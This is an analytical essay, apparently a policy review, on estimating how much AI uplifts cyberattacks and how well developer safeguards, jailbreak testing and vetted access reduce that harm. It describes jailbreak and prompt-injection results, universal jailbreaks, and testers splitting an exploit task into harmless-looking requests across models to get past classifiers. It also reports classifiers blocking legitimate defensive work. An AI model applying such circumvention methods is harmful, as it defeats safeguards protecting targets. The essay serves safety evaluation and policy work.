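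Old data is another problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same team, points out that models built on past attacks soon become obsolete because attackers adapt to new defences. Defenders also adapt, and some will use AI to do so. Murray and colleagues leave out most of this response because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They say the method could include it, but until it does, the estimates for more capable AI describe future attackers facing present-day defences.

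In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues reply that numbers at least make mistakes visible. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures show no such rise, people can see that it was wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. This works for very large effects, but *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds that the data on cybercrime are too incomplete for anyone to detect gradual increases due to AI directly, so even estimates made afterwards will be uncertain. An extra $150 million from one kind of ransomware would be too small to detect in a worldwide total of hundreds of billions. A better test would be to track a narrow category of attack that insurers or the police record consistently, and find out how many of the attackers had used AI.

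The experts' disagreements also go beyond ordinary variation. An expert far from the group's average should normally give a wide range, to allow for being wrong. Murray and colleagues scored how well each expert did this, and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

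Publishing specific numbers is supposed to help experts identify exactly where they differ, and the workshop on ransomware provides some support for that. Several participants argued that a new gang's main obstacle is reputation, because victims pay only criminals whose threats they believe, and established ransomware services are selective about partners. One had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. AI would do little about either obstacle. Others expected newcomers to manage without an established service, especially in countries with weak policing. Researchers could investigate this disagreement by checking how many recent attacks came from unknown groups. But it took human experts to find it, and in eight of the nine scenarios no human experts estimated the effect of AI. The simulated experts agreed more closely, which Murray and colleagues concede may only mean that the five characters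 were too similar.

Murray and colleagues don't present their estimates as precise. They call their results illustrative, advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and give a range whose top is 200 times its bottom. Even that range may be too narrow, because it reflects the uncertainty the estimators recognised in each quantity but leaves out doubts about the formula, such as whether an attacker really has to pass every stage.

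The range may also understate rare disasters. Murray and colleagues accept that the loss per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that a few enormous losses account for much of the total, and that experts find these losses hard to judge by intuition. One remedy is to study extreme cases separately, as GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does for self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, which damaged computers around the world in 2017. It divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and identifies one main bottleneck, developing exceptionally powerful attack code. If that is right, a guardrail on this ability could matter more than refusals at every other stage.

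A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post that argues for this kind of modelling, questions whether multiplying separate estimates is worthwhile, since it may be less informative than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. For example, attacks might increase rapidly once they became very profitable, and a product of separate estimates could miss that. The ransomware figures support this concern to some extent. On the rough values in the table, AI more than doubles the ransom that a gang can expect from each attempt, from about $10,500 to $23,000, but the total number of attempts rises by only 29 per cent. The simulated experts had reasons for expecting restraint, such as the risk of arrest, but the calculation does not link profit to the number of attackers, so each estimator has to remember to account for it.

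A direct estimate of total damage would avoid the missing link, but it would conceal the expert's reasoning and couldn't show what happens if a model refuses to help at one stage. The division into stages is therefore worth keeping for judging guardrails, even if the resulting total is no more accurate. The post makes a modest claim for the approach, comparing the first AI risk models to WASH-1400, a pioneering 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* likewise expects the early estimates to be imperfect and to improve as people dispute them.

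In the meantime, Murray and colleagues recommend using the results for comparisons, such as which attacks defenders should worry about most. Comparing two stages within a scenario is safer than comparing scenarios, because the stages share the same estimators and the same assumptions about gangs and victims. The simulated experts also tended to narrow the ranges, which affected some scenarios more than others and, in two of them, helped turn an expected rise into a fall.

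## A safety case that turns the strength of safeguards into expected harm

Goemans and colleagues' safety case doesn't work for the most advanced AI models, which are capable enough to help attackers. The developers of these models have to argue instead that safeguards keep attackers from getting that help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this kind of argument a control safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works one out from start to finish for an imaginary developer.

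The developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards in place, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm a year. Clymer and colleagues leave the type of harm open and suggest measuring it in deaths or financial damage. They probably had biological weapons in mind, since a few lines refer to novices developing pathogens. Much of the argument also applies to cyberattacks, but some of its assumptions do not.

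### From testers' hours to expected harm

The case covers only novices, meaning individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The imaginary developer has trained its model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen each request and answer. It also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report jailbreaks. Every day, it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

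To measure how well this works, experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Testers then try to get the answers, in whatever order and wording they like. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the model had answered after a given amount of time. The developer doesn't ban the testers' accounts, because that would interrupt the work, but it adds the delay each ban would have caused, which is estimated in a separate test.

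The next step is to work out what this delay does to novices. Experts estimate how many attempts happen in a year (a), how much damage a successful one does (D), and how long novices are willing to keep trying, which is a distribution f(t) over time t. They also estimate the chance of success after time t without the assistant, p_none(t), and with an unguarded version of it, p_pre(t). If p_post(t) is the chance of success with the guarded assistant, the expected harm that the assistant adds is

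a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

The integral is the average increase in a novice's chance of success. Nobody can observe p_post directly, so Clymer and colleagues derive it from the testers' results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is how many a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Under this formula, a novice who faces safeguards makes the same progress as one who doesn't, but more slowly. The number of attempts stays fixed, so all the benefit of the safeguards comes from novices giving up before they succeed. In the first section's simpler formula, safeguards stopped some attackers completely and had no effect on the rest.

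Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose values that overestimate the harm. However, a developer that is pessimistic at every step may hold back an AI model that was safe to release.

### The same steps for a cyberattack

The numbers in this example are invented. The 1,000 attackers from the first section are now amateurs trying to break into small companies. Half give up after 20 days and the other half after 80. Each day's work adds 0.02 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success without the AI model and 0.06 with an unguarded one. These figures give the same average success rates as before, 1 per cent and 3 per cent, so 10 attacks succeed without the model and 30 with it. Each successful attack does $1 million of damage, and the developer's threshold is $6 million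 of added damage a year.

An attacker makes one request per day of work. If getting each request past the safeguards takes an extra half day, a day's progress takes a day and a half, and the daily gain falls from 0.06 points to 0.04.

| Extra time per request | Successful attacks | Damage the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $20 million |
| Half a day | 20 | $10 million |
| One day | 15 | $5 million |
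| Two days | 10 | None |

The developer could release the model if testers needed an extra day per request, but not if they needed only an extra half day. An extra two days would remove the uplift entirely, because the model makes attackers three times as fast and the safeguards would slow them by the same factor. Safeguards can therefore be breakable, as long as they delay attackers by roughly as much time as the model saves them.

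A more capable model therefore needs stronger safeguards. If a new version made attackers six times as fast, safeguards that still added two days per request would leave them twice as fast as they were without the model. Twenty attacks would succeed, and the model would add $10 million of damage.

### Keeping the estimate up to date

An estimate made before release can go out of date quickly, because many more people can look for jailbreaks and share them once the model is released. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the testers continue after release and watch the internet and criminal markets for new jailbreaks. If the estimate is about to cross the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

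To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a sudden and complete failure in which somebody releases a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to answer almost any harmful request. In their example, the yearly rate of harm takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt.

Cyberattacks can be much faster. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which AI models with their safeguards disabled attacked a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the attack easier, so the result doesn't show that the models could reliably break into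 a well-defended company. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Still, an attacker with a working jailbreak for such a model might need days rather than months, in which case a one-month allowance would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover harms that follow this quickly.

They also assume that a novice makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains little from making more. This is reasonable for someone who has to do laboratory work between questions, but much less reasonable for an attacker who can leave an AI system to work through a network on its own.

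### What "weak" can mean

Safeguards can be weak in at least four ways:

- The model gives harmful answers to a large share of harmful requests.
- Each harmful answer takes little effort to get.
- A single jailbreak opens up many requests.
- The developer is slow to notice a jailbreak and repair the fault.

These measures can rank two models differently. Suppose Model A is the one in the example above that delays attackers by a day per request. Model B takes 40 days to jailbreak, but the jailbroken model answers everything. The 500 attackers who would give up after 20 days don't try to jailbreak Model B, and 2 of them succeed by other means. The other 500 spend 40 days finding the jailbreak and 40 days using the model freely, and 12 of them succeed. That makes 14 successful attacks, compared with 15 for Model A.

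| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first harmful answer | 1 day | 40 days |
| Total delay for 80 harmful answers | 80 days | 40 days |
| Added damage a year if attackers keep their methods secret | $5 million | $4 million |
| Added damage a year if somebody publishes a method | About $5 million | $20 million |

Publishing a jailbreak makes little difference to Model A because each one works for only one request. For Model B, the effect depends on how quickly the developer fixes it. Suppose one jailbreak leaks each year, attackers start using it at once, and each month that it works adds about $1.3 million of damage. Model B is then safer than Model A if the developer fixes the jailbreak within about three weeks, but it exceeds the $6 million threshold if the fix takes more than six weeks. A test that only counted refusals would miss these differences, since both models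 might refuse the same share of a standard set of requests.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that covers several of these meanings. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort attackers need to turn it into an attack, and how easily they could obtain it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak takes attackers no further than their existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

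For example, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find the flaw then. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This scoring applies the idea of marginal risk to a single jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed its own rating system, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares to the standard scores for software flaws. Such ratings help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but they don't measure how many other jailbreaks attackers could still find.

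### Test results from 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*'s second Key Update, published in November 2025, says that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7 per cent chance of success.

The figure comes from developers' reports on models released between April 2024 and July 2025. It measures prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system processes, such as a web page, often to make the system act against its user. The figure is evidence about safeguards in general, but it doesn't measure how often a model helps a user who asks for an attack. Success rates also vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports later tests by the company Gray Swan, in which prompt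 injection worked within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia.

AISI staff test safeguards against misuse by posing as attackers and trying to get answers that break a company's rules. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested by late 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for one system. For a system released six months later, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

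That improvement doesn't necessarily apply to cyberattacks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team leader says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Cyber safeguards may have become stronger since then. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. But the tests differed, and "hacking tips" could range from basic advice to working attack code.

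AISI also found that a model's general capability was a weak predictor of its resistance to attacks. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. How much a company invested in its defences seemed to matter far more.

The nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it used software that combines known techniques into new attacks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

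| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for all domains |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Less than $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These costs are for a low-effort attacker who has FAR.AI's software. For some models, adding expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The novice in the safety case could afford even $14,000, although the true cost for the two strongest models could be much higher.

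The low figures for Grok also affect the safety case for Claude. The calculation compares a world with the developer's assistant to one without it, and attackers can use Grok in both. If Grok is equally useful for an attack, Claude adds little harm, however weak its safeguards are. This is the problem from the first section, where each developer could say that its own guardrails made no difference.

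Measures of safeguard strength conflict for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the model refused 59 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which sounds weak, while FAR.AI couldn't find a universal jailbreak. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got the model to help with cyberattacks. These results can all be correct, because the 59 per cent appears to cover only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers that screen its requests and answers, and FAR.AI's result covers only the attacks it tried.

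Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the same tests, so the share not refused fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, nearly a fivefold drop. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model resists jailbreaks better in longer interactions and is stricter with users the company has flagged as high risk, but gives no success rates for either. All of these results come from OpenAI's own tests.

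Expected harm may not have fallen by the same factor, because the model behind the safeguards also changed. GPT-6 Astra always broke into a simulated network on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so a successful jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra could do more damage. The published results don't show whether the change in safeguards or the change in model affects expected harm more.

Safeguards can also be strong in one area and absent in another. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are meant to block requests to write malicious software, and as a precaution they also block many legitimate security tasks. They don't cover fraud that involves no malicious software, although other classifiers may. Murray and colleagues estimated that the lone amateur who sends deceptive emails for invoice fraud benefited most from AI. A high score on a test of attack code would be weak evidence about that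 scenario.

### Whether testers resemble attackers

The safety case requires testers who are, on average, more competent than novices. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with a record of getting past safeguards, paying them for success, and making sure they own no shares in the company. Testers should also have at least the resources and information a novice would have.

AISI's testers often have access that a typical novice would not. When they examined OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguard systems and versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off selected protections so that they could examine others separately. AISI also expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like its seven-hour jailbreak. In this respect, the tests make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

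But a novice can use a jailbreak that someone else found. If 1,000 people each had a 1 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak within a year, at least one of them would almost certainly find one and could share it with everyone else. When jailbreaks can be shared, testers have to match the best outsider rather than the average one. Clymer and colleagues try to deal with this by continuing the tests after release, paying for reports, and buying jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for novices. These measures don't help against a group that keeps its jailbreak secret.

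Testers have another advantage because the developer tells them how good each answer is, while a real novice might follow a wrong answer for weeks. This makes the test harsher on the safeguards than real misuse would be, which is what the developer wants. The difference is probably smaller for cyberattacks than for biology, because an attacker can often find out whether code works by running it.

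### Attackers whom effort does not deter

Extra effort stops people with little time, but a state's cyber unit can assign more staff. If such a unit has ten people who each work 200 days a year, the 40 days needed to jailbreak Model B would take 2 per cent of their time, and AISI's seven hours would hardly be noticeable. In the safety case's formula, E(r) is then so small that the safeguards make almost no difference.

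Clymer and colleagues exclude this problem with a separate claim that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices. Experts have to support that claim with tests of what the model can do. The claim is plausible for a model that explains things professionals already know, but harder to defend for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step, which could save time for experts as well as novices.

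A developer of such a model would need another argument for skilled groups. It might claim that they gain little because they already have good tools, but this becomes less convincing as models improve. Or it might rely on the risk of detection to deter them. A state unit can tolerate losing an account, but it may not want to reveal its target or methods to a company that could warn the victim. This deterrence depends on how likely the developer is to recognise the operation, which a curve of testers' hours doesn't measure.

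Protecting the targets works against both skilled and unskilled attackers. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their case but explain how to include them in the calculation. Patching software faster would lower attackers' chance of success with or without AI, and measures that limit the damage from a break-in would lower D.

### Whether layers of safeguards fail together

Since no single safeguard is reliable, developers combine several. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second Key Update compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but the next may block whatever gets through. The layers are training, safeguards in the product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm.

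The benefit of adding layers of safeguards depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose that three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If they fail independently, only one request in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a request that gets past the first layer has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each later one, 25 in 1,000 get through. Testing each layer separately would show a 10 per cent failure rate in both cases, so a developer who multiplied the three rates would underestimate the failures in the second case by a factor of 25.

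There are good reasons to doubt that layers fail independently. Attackers choose requests to get past all of them. Even on systems with several layers, AISI's universal jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The daily retraining in the safety case could also create a shared weakness, because the model and the classifiers learn from the same list of known jailbreaks and may both miss a new one unlike any on the list.

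Clymer and colleagues largely avoid assuming that safeguards fail independently, because their testers face the refusals and classifiers together. Only bans are tested separately and added afterwards, as extra time. The estimate could still be wrong if the jailbreaks that get past the classifiers also keep the developer from noticing anything suspicious, because attackers would then face fewer bans than in the separate test. Safeguards are less likely to fail together when they use different information. An identity check, for example, doesn't depend on how the user words a request.

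## Similar capability released under different safeguards

Identity checks also let a company apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic and OpenAI now do this with their most capable models. The public gets a heavily guarded version, and security professionals who pass a check get a less restricted one. Both versions use the same underlying model, so comparing them shows how much of its ability the safeguards block. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models themselves, so an attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away may be able to download a substitute.

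### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, the trained parameters that determine what a model can do. Fable is for general use. Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. At release, Anthropic offered looser biology safeguards and planned to add cyber access "in the near future". Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, a tool that scans the customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review.

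Anthropic had been more cautious with earlier models of this class. In April 2026, it gave the first one, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the group that already had the preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company's warning that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's cyber abilities to cause serious damage.

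Fable 5.1 screens cyber requests in two stages. A detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines the flagged conversation, and the results of both checks determine whether it is blocked. Most of Anthropic's products send a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

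Fable will look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which is how companies usually ship commercial software. Anthropic made this distinction because defenders often have the source code and attackers often don't. The classifiers are also meant to block requests for working attacks.

Anthropic tested the model without its safeguards to measure the capabilities they block. In one test, it gave the model a set of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into exploits, which use a flaw to make a program run an attacker's code. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws in the next version. Anthropic published no such scores for Fable, because the classifiers blocked its cyber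 tests so consistently that its results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

That conclusion holds only while the classifiers work. Anyone who gets past them reaches the same model that wrote the 245 exploits. The two versions also have different users, so they don't provide the comparison described in the first section, where only the guardrails vary. If investigators found fewer attacks involving Mythos than Fable, that might be because Anthropic had vetted Mythos users. Comparing the two versions shows how safeguards change the help a person can get, but not how many attacks those safeguards prevent.

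### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI classifies a model's capability to decide which safeguards it needs. Its policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines two relevant capability levels.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
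| First model | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| When safeguards are necessary | Before release, and inside the company if the model can also work alone for long periods | During development and before release |
| Access to advanced cyber help at launch | Logged-in users, but frequent users must verify their identity | A small group of testers, then vetted defenders |

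OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model, which writes software, reached the High level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company couldn't rule this out and treated the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, sent some risky requests to a weaker model and acted against suspicious accounts.

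OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below its High threshold. The two models were close on several measures. They did equally well on puzzles from security competitions, and the newer model scored 90 per cent against the older one's 87 on a test of attacks on web applications. The newer model was slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular, an outside security lab, found a larger difference in simulated network attacks, where the newer model succeeded 86 per cent of the time and the older one 68 per cent. Any threshold will sometimes separate similar models. The two models' safeguards differ by more than their abilities do, which an assessor should take into account when comparing how they are misused.

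In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and by 1 September it believed that the model had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. Experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

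Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used serious, previously unknown flaws, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, so whether Astra meets it depends partly on how well defended a system must be to count as hardened.

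Anthropic uses different thresholds from OpenAI. It puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the lower of its two cyber tiers, because the model still depends on people for large operations and has not shown new offensive methods. Anthropic nevertheless chose to add the blocks on Fable. Readers therefore can't use OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "Tier 1" labels to judge which company's model is more dangerous or has stronger safeguards.

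### What vetting unlocks

OpenAI also publishes results for the same model under two sets of safeguards. Ordinary users get the default, while vetted defenders can apply for a looser setting called Daybreak Blue. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed. A demonstration exploit shows that a flaw is real. In a mock attack, security staff test a network with its owner's permission.

| Model and setting | Demonstration exploits | Mock attacks |
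|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% |

Under the default safeguards, the more capable model has a slightly lower completion rate. When someone openly asks for an exploit, changing the model shifts the completion rate by less than three percentage points, while changing the safeguards shifts it by at least 85. The gap would presumably be smaller for a skilled attacker who tried to get around the safeguards.

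Even vetted users do not get Astra's full capabilities. With Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially kept the most advanced features for a small group of testers. OpenAI had already loosened safeguards for defenders in May with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which differed mainly in refusing fewer requests. *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not intend that model to be significantly more capable at cyber tasks.

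### The cost to defenders

OpenAI designed these tests to find out whether defenders could still do their work. Security teams use demonstration exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, so the 2.4 per cent result means less help for defenders as well as attackers. A hospital's security team without special access will get almost no help from Astra with this part of its job.

Some refusals are mistakes. When OpenAI tested the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on a deliberately difficult set of conversations, it caught 88.8 per cent of the answers that experts considered high-risk or harmful, but only 24.1 per cent of the answers it flagged were in that category. For every 100 such answers, it would flag 89 correctly and about 280 others by mistake. The proportions would differ in everyday use, where most conversations are easier to classify and far fewer are dangerous. OpenAI accepted the false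 alarms to miss fewer attacks, but acknowledges that they can delay the discovery of real attackers because reviewers have more harmless cases to go through.

OpenAI warns that the checks on Astra may also slow or stop long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does. Anthropic left a wider safety margin because the new model is more capable.

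Fable's rule about compiled programs is probably hardest on defenders who rely on other companies' software. A hospital rarely has the source code for its scanners or patient-record system, so its staff usually can't search them for flaws in the way Fable allows. They would have to rely on the manufacturer to do so, or pass Anthropic's vetting.

Vetting also has limits. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations, but it is expanding access in phases and restricting it in places it considers high-risk. A bank with a security department is better placed to apply than a clinic with one technician. OpenAI admits that a criminal might pass the checks and get the looser safeguards, and it also plans for attackers who get them by taking over a trusted user's account.

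### How far open-weight models lag behind

None of these arrangements work for an open-weight model, because its developer has no control over downloaded copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. It estimates that the open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is close to the gap of 4 to 8 months in general ability that AISI had previously reported from outside data.

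AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, at four levels of difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI then found the closed model with the most similar score and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

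The second kind of test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyberattacks even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore probably longer than the headline range.

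AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there were only a few of them. They also lacked active defenders, and AISI couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. But AISI didn't tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities. Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it complied after a few repeated attempts.

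The same lag in months can mean a larger or smaller difference in ability. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April, with some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results don't predict this. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

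### When attackers have a substitute

By the first section's formula, Fable's guardrails prevent attacks only to the extent that Fable is better than a substitute such as GLM-5.2. How much better it is depends on the task. An open model can probably write a convincing invoice-fraud email about as well as Fable can, so refusing that request would prevent few frauds. But AISI's results give no evidence that GLM-5.2 could break into a hardened browser without help, as Astra did, so guardrails on that ability could still prevent attacks.

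The benefit of safeguards can shrink within months. OpenAI introduced its High safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and by June anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's short tasks. For such tasks, the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex would now do little to stop an attacker who knew about GLM-5.2, but they would still produce false alarms for defenders. The benefit may last longer for complete attacks, because GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated network. AISI's results don't establish that GLM-5.2 reaches OpenAI's High level, which depends partly on that kind of sustained work.

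This suggests concentrating guardrails on what only the newest models can do. Anthropic's use of Opus 4.8 as a fallback is consistent with that, since a user whose request to Fable is blocked loses only Fable's advantage over the older model. As open models catch up, a company could use a more capable fallback without giving attackers much they didn't already have.

The price of open models is unlikely to discourage attackers. At advertised prices, AISI's largest runs on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some people will still prefer a familiar chatbot to finding and setting up an open model, but that inconvenience is a much smaller obstacle than a lack of skill.

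Attackers can also combine an open model with a guarded one. Anthropic hired the company Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. In about 74 hours of work, the company's testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, they split the task into harmless-looking requests, such as explaining a type of flaw, without telling Fable the target or purpose. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

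Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable, in which case Fable added little, but it doesn't report testing this. If Anthropic is wrong, better open models could make Fable's guardrails easier to defeat, because attackers would need Fable only for the parts of a task that look innocent. OpenAI lists this tactic of splitting a task between models among its remaining risks and calls it "under-studied".

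### Delay, friction and downstream defence

Some of this evidence supports the more radical conclusion that developers can't prevent sophisticated misuse and should focus on defending the targets instead. Skilled attackers will find a jailbreak or wait a few months for an open model, so refusals mostly inconvenience honest users. Patches and backups protect a hospital whichever model the attacker uses.

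OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It said in February that it expected powerful cyber abilities to spread quickly, and that supporting defenders would be "centrally important" in the medium term. It offered some open-source projects free use of its tool for finding flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was also offering $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence. But at launch its main priority was still to impede attackers.

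The argument is weakest for new abilities. A few months without a substitute can be valuable if defenders use them, and AISI describes this lag as time to prepare. Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in hospital software that no earlier model could. Without guardrails, attackers could use the flaw against every affected hospital at once. If the guardrails hold until an open model catches up, attackers could reach only the hospitals that still haven't patched the flaw by then.

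| Share of remaining hospitals that install the patch each month | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 87% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% |

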